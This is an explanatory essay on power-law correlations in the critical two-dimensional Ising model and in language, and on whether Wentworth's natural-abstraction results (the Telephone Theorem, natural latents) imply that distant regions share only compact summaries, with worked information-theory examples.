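# Power-law correlations at critical points and in natural language, and whether distant regions share only compact summaries

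## The claim that distant things share only a compact summary

Two parts of a physical system are usually less correlated the farther apart they are. In most magnets, at most temperatures, the correlation between two atoms falls exponentially with distance and is negligible beyond some short length. At the critical temperature, where a warming magnet loses the last of its magnetisation, the correlation falls as a power of the distance, which is far slower. Researchers have reported a similar slow decay in written language, between letters hundreds of characters apart.

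Slow decay of this kind matters to an argument about abstraction, the practice of describing a complicated thing by a few high-level facts and ignoring the rest. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want), has argued that the world is structured in a way that makes this possible. For most physical systems, Wentworth (2021) wrote in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information relevant far away is "much lower-dimensional than the system itself". Physics is local, so one object can affect a distant one only through everything in between, and each stage adds noise that hides most of the detail. The motions of individual molecules in a resistor make no difference at the other end of the circuit, where only the resistor's relation between voltage and current matters. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner,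 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to track where the cat is heading but can ignore the motion of each hair, because noise hides those effects before they could reach it.

The argument that distant regions share only a compact summary relies on dependence decaying quickly with distance. In natural language and in magnets at their critical point, dependence decays slowly, so the summary may not stay small.

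### Shared information and screening-off

An example will help define the terms. Ann and Ben take the same train to work, and it is late on half of all days. When the train is late, each of them reaches the office late with probability 0.9, since each occasionally runs to make up time. When it is on time, each is late with probability 0.1, since each occasionally stops for coffee. Given whether the train is late, Ann's decision to run or stop for coffee is independent of Ben's.

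Before any news of Ben, Ann's lateness is a coin toss, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. A colleague who sees Ben's empty desk can guess that Ann is late as well, and will be right 82 per cent of the time. That leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about Ann. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits that knowing one removes from the uncertainty about the other, so here it is 0.32 bits. In symbols,

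I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B),

where H(A) is the uncertainty (entropy) of A and H(A | B) is what remains of it once B is known. The quantity is symmetric: Ann's desk is exactly as informative about Ben.

Suppose the colleague already knows whether the train was late. Seeing Ben's desk then doesn't help them guess about Ann, because only the train connected the two. Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), is the number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known, averaged over the values of C. Here it is zero, which means that C screens off A from B.

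A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off a whole region from everything outside it. If Ann's household can affect the office only through the time she arrives and what she says on the phone, then those two things form the household's Markov blanket. Someone who knows both would learn nothing more about the office from finding out who burned the toast or which child lost a shoe. The definition doesn't require a blanket to be small, so it could include everything Ann says in a three-hour phone call.

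### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's main formal result on information at a distance is the Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line. In the September 2021 update to his project *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he presents it as the most exciting result of six months' work.

The claim starts from a source, M₀, surrounded by nested Markov blankets M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. In one of Wentworth's illustrations, the source is a toaster whose temperature someone wants to infer from a thermometer across the room, and the blankets are successive shells of air between the two. Each blanket screens off everything inside it from everything outside it, so the blankets form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each member depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

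Along such a chain, information about the source cannot rise. The standard rules for mutual information give the loss at each step exactly:

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0.

The right side of the equation is the information shell n would still add about the toaster after we measure shell n+1. It is a mutual information, so it cannot be negative. The information a shell carries about the toaster therefore never rises as n increases. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must converge, and the losses from one shell to the next must shrink towards zero.

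Consider what a vanishing loss means. Shell n then adds nothing about the toaster to shell n+1, and shell n+1 never added anything to shell n, because the chain structure rules it out. The two shells support the same forecast of the toaster's state. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for that forecast, meaning the probability distribution over M₀ given shell n. In the limit

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

This equation is a deterministic constraint between neighbouring shells, and whatever information survives to great distances survives in the value of f.

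The shells can also be moments in time. Wentworth describes balls bouncing elastically in a closed box, a toy version of a gas. Collisions amplify any small uncertainty about the balls' positions and velocities, until an early snapshot can be used to predict only the quantities that never change, which are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume. The ideal gas law uses these same quantities.

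Wentworth's summary of the theorem in the project update, that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", is a little too strong. As Chan, Lang and Jenner point out in an appendix to their review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), the equation between neighbouring shells may fail at every finite step and become true only in the limit. This happens in one of Wentworth's own examples, where people keep cutting new pieces of string to match old ones and only the average length carries the information.

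### What happens before the limit

One of Leon Lang's two objections to the original argument concerns convergence. Wentworth's proof covers the case where the information stops falling at some step. In reality it may keep falling forever by smaller and smaller amounts, and the original text had no precise statement for that case. Lang's own version, *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, is exact but narrow. It shows that, for variables with finitely many values, two neighbouring layers have equal information about M₀ if and only if there is a function of each layer such that the two functions agree with probability one and each preserves all of its layer's information about M₀.

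The joint review by Chan, Lang and Jenner later closed part of this gap by proving that the forecasts fₙ(Mₙ) converge in probability to some limiting variable, so the chance of a discrepancy above any fixed size goes to zero. It does not establish a rate of convergence, and no rate could hold for all chains. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objected more bluntly in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023) that the theorem has content only in the infinite case, and that this content is not the limit of sensible statements about finite cases.

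The theorem considers only the limit at infinite distance, so it doesn't distinguish slow decay from fast decay. Suppose the information about the source in shell n falls as 1/n. The step from shell 1,000 to shell 1,001 loses about a thousandth of what is left, and the step after shell 1,000,000 loses about a millionth. Over any short stretch far from the source, the information looks conserved, even though it approaches zero in the limit. If the information instead halves at every shell, the limit is also zero, but a thermometer a thousand shells away is useless, whereas in the first case it still has a use. Most of the abstractions people care about also concern finite distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention the speed of a rotating gear, which matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy.

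Lang's other objection is that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed as the thing to predict and moves the layer that serves as evidence outwards. An abstraction is supposed to be a summary of one nearby thing that helps predict many different distant things. This is easy to repair along a single chain, since a summary of the toaster that suffices for predicting shell 10 also suffices for every shell beyond it. But the repair does not show that the summary can leave out much of the toaster, and it does not cover distant things in other directions, on other chains.

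Some numerical evidence on that last point predates the theorem. Wentworth (2021), in *Computing Natural Abstractions*, simulated a network of 50,000 random variables laid out on a plane, each a weighted sum of a few neighbours plus Gaussian noise. He picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and computed the matrix of covariances between them. In a Gaussian system, the rank of this matrix is the number of variables that a complete summary of one neighbourhood needs for predicting the other. He found a rank of at most seven, and probably about three, with the rest lost in numerical error. When he replaced one neighbourhood with a different distant one, two of the summary variables hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.996 between the old and new versions. In this network, at least, roughly the same summary worked for predicting two different neighbourhoods.

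The network also gives the summary a size, which the theorem does not. As the *Overview* shows, the theorem gives no reason to expect the summary to be small. A chain in which every layer copies the previous one without error satisfies the theorem, and its "summary" is the whole original message, however long. Wentworth had once cited the theorem as a reason to expect distant parts to interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". He accepted the criticism, saying that intuitions from physics had persuaded him that deterministic constraints come in small numbers, and that in hindsight this is arguably not true in general.

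### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work drops the chain and the infinite limit. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model adds to explain dependence among observed ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, single out the latents that meet two conditions with respect to chosen parts of a system. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent of each other given the latent. The second, redundancy, is that each part alone is enough to work out the latent's value. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and chunks that are not too close together are independent given the temperature.

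Both conditions have a tolerance of ε bits. For two parts, mediation holds to within ε when their conditional mutual information given the latent is at most ε. Redundancy holds to within ε when at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after seeing any one part.

The late train passes the mediation test perfectly but does badly on redundancy, since seeing only Ann's desk leaves 0.47 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about whether the train was late. If two carriages of a hundred passengers each replace Ann and Ben, the latent does well on redundancy too, because the number of late people from either carriage almost certainly shows whether the train was late. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with a die of unknown bias. A single roll reveals little about the bias, but each half of a thousand rolls gives a decent estimate, and the halves are independent given the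 bias. Whether a natural latent exists can therefore depend on how large the parts are.

The paper's central theorem is that any latent that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant, so every other mediator must determine it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, and any two natural latents are equivalent up to relabelling. When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up in a controlled way. In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median, and then repeats the process. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, and the theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

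An exact natural latent for two parts exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each of them determines with certainty. This is the Telephone Theorem's deterministic constraint, applied at a finite distance. The approximate theory also has a gap. An earlier definition allowed the latent some randomness of its own, and the authors believed they had proved that an approximate latent of this stochastic kind always implies one of the stricter kind. They have since withdrawn the proof in an update to their post announcing the paper, also titled *Natural Latents*.

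The definition of a natural latent does not limit its size. For two copies of the same encyclopaedia, the natural latent is the full text. The tolerance ε can also make the claim trivial. If two parts share less than ε bits in total, a constant latent, which contains no information, meets both conditions to within ε. Almost any pair of small objects will pass if they are far enough apart, so a small natural latent would be significant only for regions large enough to share a good deal of information.

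### Four questions that "screening-off" runs together

People who say that distant things are screened off from each other, given a summary, may have any of four questions in mind:

- How fast does the two-point mutual information decay? This is the mutual information between two single symbols, or two single atoms, a given distance apart.
- Does some layer in between screen the two sides off exactly?
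- How many bits does the smallest sufficient summary need? A summary, in the sense used from now on, is a function of one region that keeps all, or nearly all, of the region's information about another. It is compact if its size in bits stays bounded, or grows very slowly, as the region grows.
- How much do two large regions share altogether? This is the block mutual information.

Two-point mutual information can understate how much information two regions share. Suppose one region contains two fair, independent coins, and a distant region contains one coin that shows heads exactly when the first two match. Neither of the first two coins alone gives any information about the distant one, so the two-point mutual information is zero for every pair. The block mutual information is one bit, because the first two coins together determine the third.

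A summary can screen off a region exactly without being compact. When variables interact only with their neighbours, the boundary of a region is a Markov blanket for its interior, whatever the rate at which correlations decay. But the boundary grows with the region, so it is not a compact summary. Wentworth checked this in the simulated network by widening one neighbourhood step by step. The number of boundary variables rose while the number of summary variables stayed flat, so the boundary was much larger than an adequate summary needed to be.

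A summary can also be larger than the information it is meant to preserve. Suppose one region holds a whole number k between 1 and 1,024, with all values equally likely, and the other holds the result of one coin flip that lands heads with probability k/1,025. The two regions share only about 0.28 bits. But each value of k gives a different chance of heads, so a summary that loses none of the shared information must identify k exactly, which takes ten bits. Recording only which eighth of the range contains k takes three bits and preserves 0.27 of the 0.28 bits. The size of the summary can therefore depend heavily on whether it must preserve all the shared information or only "nearly all", and an exact summary may be huge because it keeps distinctions that hardly matter to prediction.

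An inequality connects the last two questions on the list. A summary that keeps all the information one region contains about another must be at least as large, in bits, as the block mutual information between them. So if the block mutual information grows without bound as the regions grow, no summary of bounded size can keep all of that information. The converse is false, as the example with the coin and the number k shows.

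### Why a power law looks like trouble

Dependence decays exponentially when its strength at distance r is proportional to e^(−r/ξ). The constant ξ is the correlation length, and each further ξ of distance divides the dependence by e, about 2.7. Dependence decays as a power law when its strength is proportional to r^(−a) for some fixed positive a. Doubling the distance then divides the dependence by 2^a, whether the distance goes from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million.

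The exponential quantity falls much faster than the power law. With ξ = 10 and a = 1, moving from distance 10 to distance 100 cuts the exponential quantity by a factor of about 8,100 and the power law by a factor of ten. At distance 1,000, relative to their values at distance 10, the exponential quantity has fallen to about 10⁻⁴³, which is practically zero, and the power law to one hundredth.

When a system has a finite correlation length ξ, "far apart" means many times ξ. One can divide the system into chunks separated by gaps of a few dozen ξ and treat any remaining dependence as either zero or the result of a conserved quantity. The gas example relies on this by using chunks that are not too close together. A power law has no such length. At a critical point ξ is infinite, and no gap is wide enough to make neglecting the remaining dependence obviously safe, because any gap is narrow compared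 with a large enough region.

Wentworth anticipated this difficulty and deliberately set the weights in the simulated network at the threshold between two regimes, one where noise wipes out everything over a distance and one where a single component dominates the whole system. He reasoned that a system that abstracts well at the critical point should abstract well everywhere. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about power laws because the experiment did not measure how correlation fell with distance. It also counted variables by the size of their covariances, but a direction in which both neighbourhoods vary very little can have a tiny covariance and still carry information.

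Two passages of 1,000 characters each form a million pairs with one character from each passage, and under a power law the characters in every pair are slightly dependent. These weak dependences might all come from one fact, such as the subject that both passages discuss, and then a few bits would be enough to summarize them. They might equally come from many separate facts, in which case any adequate summary would have to grow with the passages. The two-point mutual information can decay at the same rate in both cases.

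## A chain of symbols, where dependence decays exponentially

A string of symbols can form a Markov chain, just as the shells of air around Wentworth's toaster do. Suppose the first symbol is A or B with equal probability. Each later symbol repeats its predecessor with probability 0.9 and switches to the other letter with probability 0.1, so runs of As and Bs average ten letters each. This chain is simple enough that we can work out by hand how fast dependence decays, what screens off one part from another, and how large a summary has to be.

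### How fast the dependence falls

Let s(r) be the probability that two symbols r places apart are the same. Two symbols r + 1 places apart match if the symbols at distance r matched and the last step was a repeat, or if they differed and the last step was a switch:

s(r + 1) = 0.9 s(r) + 0.1 (1 − s(r)) = 0.1 + 0.8 s(r).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives s(r + 1) − ½ = 0.8 (s(r) − ½), so each step multiplies the excess over ½ by 0.8. Since s(0) = 1, we get s(r) = (1 + 0.8^r)/2. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the correlation between two symbols is the probability that they match minus the probability that they differ, which is 0.8^r. The correlation length is about 4.5 symbols.

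The mutual information follows from the same probability. Someone who knows one symbol is as uncertain about the other as about a coin that lands heads with probability s(r). Write h(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin with probability p of heads. The two-point mutual information is then 1 − h(s(r)). The function h is flat at its peak, p = ½, so a slight bias in the coin removes an amount of uncertainty proportional to the square of the bias. For a small correlation c the amount is c²/(2 ln 2) bits, and therefore

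I(r) ≈ 0.8^(2r) / (2 ln 2) bits.

For neighbouring symbols this approximation gives 0.46 bits, while the exact value is 0.53. At distance 10 it is accurate to within one per cent and gives about 0.008 bits, enough to guess one symbol from the other correctly 55 per cent of the time. At distance 100 the mutual information is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ bits and the correlation is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Telling that correlation from zero would take more than 10¹⁹ pairs of symbols.

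### One symbol is enough

The probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Once the current symbol is known, earlier symbols therefore give no further information about any later symbol, however far ahead.

This also determines how much information the past and future share. For someone who has seen none of the past, the first of the next m symbols carries one bit of uncertainty, and each later one carries h(0.1) = 0.47 bits, the uncertainty about whether a switch occurs. For someone who has seen the past, all m symbols carry 0.47 bits each. Two adjacent blocks therefore share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, regardless of their lengths.

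Two adjacent blocks of 1,000 symbols have a million pairs of symbols between them. The mutual information of these pairs adds up to about 3.7 bits, seven times the mutual information between the blocks, because the pairs repeat the same information. If the last symbol of the first block is ten steps from the first symbol of the second, the blocks share 0.008 bits, exactly as much as those two symbols share.

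An exact summary of the past is larger than the 0.53 bits of information it preserves about the future. Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Statistical Complexity of Simple 1D Spin Systems*, measure the summary's size by grouping all pasts that lead to the same forecast and taking the entropy of the groups. This chain has two groups, pasts that end in A and pasts that end in B, so the summary takes one bit. They show that, for chains of this kind, the summary's size equals the shared information plus the randomness of each new symbol, which here is 0.53 + 0.47 = 1 bit.

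### Why the second eigenvalue sets the rate

The chain's rule fits in a table of probabilities called the transition matrix, with one column for each current symbol and one row for each possible next symbol:

| | from A | from B |
|---|---|---|
| to A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| to B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Applying the matrix to a pair of probabilities for A and B gives the probabilities one step later. Two patterns keep their shape under this operation and change only in size. These are the matrix's eigenvectors, and the factors by which they change are its eigenvalues. The pattern (½, ½) has eigenvalue 1 and the pattern (½, −½) has eigenvalue 0.8. Certainty that the first symbol is A, written (1, 0), is the sum of the two patterns. After r steps it has become

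(½, ½) + 0.8^r (½, −½).

The first term is the forecast made without knowing the starting symbol. Only the second term depends on that symbol, and each step shrinks it by multiplying it by the second eigenvalue.

*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2017) extends this calculation to any finite number of states. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and its eigenvector gives the long-run frequencies of the states. Every other eigenvector's contribution is multiplied by its eigenvalue at each step, so the eigenvalue with the second-largest magnitude, λ₂, dominates the decay at large distances. Forecasts therefore differ from the long-run frequencies by an amount proportional to λ₂^r. These differences sum to zero over the possible symbols, so the first-order terms in the mutual information cancel, and it falls as λ₂^(2r).

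In their proof, Lin and Tegmark replace mutual information with a more convenient quantity, "rational mutual information", and treat the two as equal when dependence is weak. Their expansion omits a term half as large as the one it keeps, so rational mutual information is actually about twice the mutual information. This factor of two doesn't affect the decay rate.

### Which chains must decay exponentially

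Lin and Tegmark's theorem requires a chain with finitely many states to be irreducible, meaning that every state can eventually lead to every other, and aperiodic, meaning that it does not cycle through groups of states in a fixed order. Together these conditions make the magnitude of λ₂ less than 1, so the mutual information between two symbols decays exponentially towards zero with the distance between them.

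An appendix to the journal version, *Critical Behavior in Physics and Probabilistic Formal Languages* (2017), covers the exceptions. Suppose the first symbol determines whether a string uses Latin or Cyrillic letters, and the alphabets never mix. This chain is reducible, and any symbol reveals the alphabet of all the others, so the mutual information levels off at a positive constant. The same happens in a periodic chain such as ABABAB, where one symbol determines all the others. If several eigenvalues tie for second-largest magnitude, the exponential may be multiplied by a factor that grows as a power of the distance, but the exponential still dominates at large distances.

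The theorem also covers hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state follows a Markov chain and each visible symbol depends only on the current state. Two visible symbols cannot share more information than the hidden states behind them, so their mutual information decays at least as fast. (Some grammars that generate text along a tree escape the theorem, and Lin and Tegmark prove that they can produce power laws.)

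Block mutual information is also limited, because the visible past and future are independent given the hidden state. With n hidden states, they share at most log₂ n bits, so a model with 1,000 states allows at most ten bits. But the visible past does not always reveal the hidden state. The best forecast uses the probability of each state given the whole past, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values, so an exact summary of the past may need far more than log₂ n bits.

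A nearly exact forecast needs only a window of recent symbols. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves that, for tolerances ε that are not too small, a window with length proportional to log n divided by ε gives a forecast with an average error of at most √ε.

Lin and Tegmark write that "no Markov process whatsoever" can produce a power law, but their proof uses finite matrices, and the claim fails for chains with infinitely many states. One counterexample is a machine that picks A or B by a fair coin toss, prints the letter for a random number of steps, and then tosses again. The chance that a run between tosses lasts at least k steps is 1/k². The machine's state is the current letter and the number of steps left, which has no upper limit. Two symbols are correlated only if no toss separates them. For symbols r steps apart, the probability of that is roughly 0.6/r, so the mutual information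 falls as 1/r². At distance 100 it is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ bits, some 15 orders of magnitude more than in the two-letter chain. Yet the state's entropy is only about 3.4 bits, so past and future can share at most that much information, however long they are.

Infinitely many states can also make the shared information unlimited. *On Hidden Markov Processes with Infinite Excess Entropy* (Dębowski, 2012) constructs a machine that picks a whole number and prints its binary digits, then filler of about the same length, then the digits again. Very long numbers turn up often enough that the hidden state has infinite entropy. When the boundary between past and future falls in the filler, the past contains a number that the future will repeat, and a summary of the past has to include all its digits. The block mutual information grows as a power of the block length, with an exponent between 0 and 1 that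 depends on how common long numbers are.

Even for finite chains, the theorem applies only in the limit of large distances. A chain whose next symbol depends on the last 1,000 symbols is still a finite Markov chain if each possible string of 1,000 counts as a state, and over shorter distances its correlations can follow almost any pattern of decay. Lin and Tegmark reply that such a model is impossible in practice, since with four symbols it needs about 10⁶⁰² parameters, but that figure assumes a separate entry for every possible past. A model with hidden states can need far fewer parameters, and a few exponentials with correlation lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 symbols can together look like a power law over the distances a researcher measures. A measured power law is therefore weaker evidence against finite hidden Markov models than it would seem from the theorem alone.

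### The same chain as a magnet

Physicists know the two-letter chain as the one-dimensional Ising model. Each atom in a row has a spin that points up or down, and two neighbouring spins have 2J less energy when they point the same way. With the temperature T in units of energy, the odds that two neighbours match are e^(2J/T) to one. When J/T = ln 3, the odds are nine to one, and the spins have exactly the same statistics as the As and Bs.

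*Solution of the 1-Dimensional Ising Model*, lecture notes from Stanford's SLAC laboratory, derives the correlation between spins r places apart as (tanh J/T)^r. The derivation uses a transfer matrix, which lists a weight for each combination of neighbouring spins, and tanh J/T is the ratio of its second eigenvalue to its first. If the correlation length is 4.5 spins, halving the temperature increases it to about 40. The length is finite at every temperature above zero, so the row of spins has no critical temperature.

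The notes give Lev Landau's explanation. Reversing every spin beyond some point in the row creates only one mismatched pair, which adds the same energy however many spins are reversed. A longer row has more places where a mismatch can occur, so at any temperature above zero, a long enough row breaks up into stretches of up spins and stretches of down spins.

Lin and Tegmark present their theorem as a counterpart to the rule that one-dimensional systems have no phase transitions. Cuesta and Sánchez, in *General non-existence theorem for phase transitions in one-dimensional systems*, show that this rule holds only under certain conditions. If each site has finitely many states, interactions have a finite range, and no configuration has infinite energy, every entry in the transfer matrix is positive. A standard theorem about positive matrices then guarantees that the largest eigenvalue stays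 separate from the rest, which rules out a transition.

Without these conditions a transition is possible. One of their examples is a zipper that opens only from one end, so a link cannot open while an earlier one is closed. Opening a link takes energy ε, but an open link can point in any of G directions. The forbidden configurations put zeros in the matrix, and its two largest eigenvalues become equal at temperature ε/ln G. The zipper stays shut below that temperature and opens above it. Transitions can also occur when each site has infinitely many states, or when interactions reach along the whole row and weaken no faster than the inverse square of distance.

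### A chain that never forgets

Making switches rarer in the two-letter chain lengthens its memory without enlarging the summary:

| Probability of a switch | Correlation length (symbols) | Information shared by past and future (bits) | Exact summary (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

In the last row every symbol is identical. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, a paper on how language models handle long texts, use a version of this chain with M possible symbols. The first symbol is equally likely to be any of the M, and each later one copies its predecessor. The chain is reducible because no state leads to another. Its two-point mutual information stays at log₂ M bits at every distance, and its block mutual information is also log₂ M bits, for blocks of any length. With 50,000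 possible symbols, both are 15.6 bits.

In a string that repeats one symbol, the first symbol determines the millionth, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that two-point mutual information can suggest strong long-range dependence where none exists. But longer blocks share no more information than shorter ones, and any single symbol is a complete summary. The repeated symbol is also an exact natural latent for the parts of the string.

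A chain whose dependence decays fast can still need a large summary. Suppose 100 independent copies of the original two-letter chain run side by side, and the 100 letters at each position count as one symbol. The second eigenvalue is still 0.8, so dependence decays at the same rate. But past and future now share 53 bits of information, and an exact summary takes 100 bits.

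## The Ising magnet at its critical temperature

Unlike a row of spins, a flat grid has a critical temperature. Reversing a patch of spins on a grid creates a mismatched pair at every step along the patch's outline, so larger patches take more energy to reverse, and the grid can stay magnetised above absolute zero.

### The model and its three regimes

The two-dimensional Ising model has a spin at every point of an endless square grid, with the value +1 for up and −1 for down. Each spin interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. The energy of an arrangement is

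E = −Σ σᵢσⱼ,

where the sum runs over all neighbouring pairs and the interaction strength J is the unit of energy. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−E/T), so matching neighbours dominate at low temperatures, while at very high temperatures all arrangements are about equally likely.

Ernst Ising solved the row of spins in the 1920s and wrongly concluded that grids would not magnetise either. Rudolf Peierls showed otherwise in 1936 by counting outlines, as Duminil-Copin explains in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022). Any particular outline of length k around a given spin has a probability of at most e^(−2k/T), and there are at most about k × 4^k such outlines. At low temperatures the total over all lengths is small, so most spins lie outside any reversed patch. In 1941 Hans Kramers and Gregory Wannier found an exact relation that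 pairs each low temperature with a high one. If there is only one transition, they reasoned, it must happen at the temperature that pairs with itself:

T_c = 2 / ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.27.

Lars Onsager's exact solution of the model, published in 1944, confirmed this value.

G(r) is the correlation between two spins a distance r apart, which match with probability (1 + G(r))/2. Above the critical temperature T_c, G(r) falls exponentially with r, apart from a slowly changing factor. At 6% above T_c, for instance, the correlation length is about ten spins.

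Below T_c, the correlation levels off instead of falling to zero. It settles at m², where m is the magnetisation, the average value of a spin when most spins point up. Onsager's formula for it is

m = (1 − sinh(2/T)⁻⁴)^(1/8).

At T = 2, which is 12 per cent below the critical temperature, m is 0.91. About 96 per cent of spins then point the majority's way, and two spins match 92 per cent of the time however far apart they are, so their mutual information stays at 0.58 bits. All of this lasting dependence comes from whether the majority points up or down. Once that direction is known, the remaining correlation falls exponentially with distance, according to formulas in an appendix to *Freezing transition of the directed polymer in a 1+d random medium*.

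At T_c, spin correlations do not level off at a plateau, because the magnetisation is zero, and do not decay exponentially, because the correlation length is infinite. Quanta Magazine's *The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science* (2020) describes a critical grid as a mixture of islands of aligned spins of all sizes, "from dots to continents".

A magnet near T_c also behaves this way over short enough distances. Its correlation length is inversely proportional to the gap between its temperature and T_c. Duminil-Copin explains that the magnet looks critical over distances much shorter than this length and disordered over much longer ones. At 0.06 per cent above T_c, the correlation length is about 1,000 spins.

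### Dependence between single spins

For large distances at T_c, Smilga, in *Critical amplitudes in two-dimensional theories*, gives the correlation as

G(r) ≈ 0.703 r^(−1/4).

The constant comes from an exact calculation along the grid's diagonals. Two spins that are N rows and N columns apart have a correlation of about 0.645 N^(−1/4). The distance between them is r = √2 N, so in terms of r the correlation is about 0.703 r^(−1/4). The formula is meant for large r, but it is accurate to one per cent even for nearest neighbours, whose exact correlation is 1/√2.

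The mutual information follows from the same approximation as for the two-letter chain:

I(r) ≈ G(r)² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.36 r^(−1/2) bits.

At the critical temperature, the mutual information between two spins halves when the distance between them quadruples, which gives a slope of −1/2 on a log-log plot. Lin and Tegmark plot this line as a physical benchmark beside their measurements of text, music and DNA.

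The table compares the critical magnet with a row of spins whose correlation length is 10.

| Distance | Critical grid (bits) | Row with correlation length 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 10,000 | 0.0036 | 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ |

At distance 10, the two systems are hard to tell apart. At distance 10,000, the correlation in the critical magnet is still 0.07, and a thousand independent snapshots would probably be enough to detect it. The correlation in the row at that distance is too small for any conceivable experiment to detect.

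### How nearest neighbours produce such reach

Spins that interact only with their neighbours can still be noticeably correlated across 10,000 sites. Lecture notes from MIT explain this by counting the paths between spins. The quantity t = tanh(1/T) measures how reliably one bond transmits a spin's direction to the next spin. In a single row, only one path connects two spins r sites apart, so their correlation is t^r.

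A grid has many paths, most of them roundabout. Each path's contribution shrinks with its length ℓ as t^ℓ, but the number of paths grows roughly as 4^ℓ, because a path can leave each site in four directions. Long paths therefore add little in total when 4t is less than 1, but when 4t reaches 1, the growth in their number offsets the shrinking contribution of each, and arbitrarily long paths matter.

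At T_c, t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so a single straight path of 100 bonds would give a correlation of about 5 × 10⁻³⁹. The roundabout paths raise the correlation at that distance to 0.22 in the real magnet.

The count is approximate because it lets paths cross themselves and reuse bonds. It puts the transition at t = 0.25, or at 0.33 if paths may not immediately reverse, both of which are too low. It also gives the wrong power of distance in fewer than four dimensions, where long random paths cross often. The argument explains why a transition can occur, but the exponent of 1/4 has to come from the exact solution.

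### A ring of spins screens exactly at every temperature

Draw a closed ring of spins on the grid, with no bond running directly from a spin inside it to a spin outside. The energy then splits into two parts:

E = E₁(inside, ring) + E₂(ring, outside).

Bonds between two ring spins can go into either part. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−E₁/T) × e^(−E₂/T). If the ring's spins are held at known values, the first factor depends only on the inside and the second only on the outside, so the two sides are independent:

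I(inside; outside | ring) = 0.

This argument holds at any temperature above zero. Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues (2007), in *Area laws in quantum systems*, state the same property for every classical system in thermal equilibrium whose interactions have a finite range. Screening-off therefore still holds at the critical temperature. A spin at the centre of the ring is correlated with spins far outside it, but someone who knows the whole ring learns nothing more about the centre from the spins outside.

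Abstraction depends on whether the ring can be compressed. The smallest ring, the four neighbours of a single spin, compresses well. At T_c the odds that the central spin points up are 34 to one if all four neighbours point up, about six to one if three do, and one to one if two do. The odds depend only on how many neighbours point up, so an exact summary needs only five values to cover the ring's 16 arrangements.

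Larger rings hardly compress if the summary must be exact. Of the 40 spins in a ring around a 10 × 10 block, 32 each touch a different spin in the block, and flipping any of these changes the odds for the spin it touches. The other eight meet the block in pairs at its four corners, where only the sum of each pair matters. An exact summary must therefore keep nearly all the detail in the ring, and its size grows with the perimeter. This holds at every finite temperature above zero, even where correlations die out within a few spins, so the summary's size mostly reflects detail that matters only close to the ring. A summary that keeps nearly all the information about spins farther away might be much smaller.

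### The boundary limits what two regions share

Exact screening also limits the block mutual information. Let A be a region and B everything outside it. Only the spins at A's edge interact with B, so they screen off the rest of A. Wolf and colleagues use this to show that

I(A; B) = I(edge of A; edge of B) ≤ number of spins in the edge of A,

with the information in bits. A block of 100 × 100 spins contains 10,000 spins but only 396 at its edge, so it shares at most 396 bits with the rest of the grid, at T_c or at any other temperature. The slow decay between single spins cannot make the shared information grow with the block's area. (Some quantum systems at zero temperature do exceed boundary scaling at a critical point, by a logarithmic factor.)

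The limit still grows with the block, so it doesn't show that a compact summary exists. The two regions also share at least as much information as any pair of spins, one from each region. Wolf and colleagues prove a lower bound that, for one spin in each region, is G²/(2 ln 2) bits, the same expression as the approximation for I(r).

Wilms, Troyer and Verstraete (2010), in *Mutual information in classical spin models*, calculated how much of the permitted information the two halves of a very long cylinder of spins actually share. The cylinder had 32 or 64 spins around its circumference. The shared information peaked in the disordered phase, about seven per cent above the critical temperature T_c, rather than at T_c as they had expected. The peak moved further from T_c as they enlarged the cylinder, and they could not establish where it would settle. A square block inside a larger square gave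 a similar result. Adjacent regions therefore share the most information at a different temperature from the one at which correlation decays most slowly.

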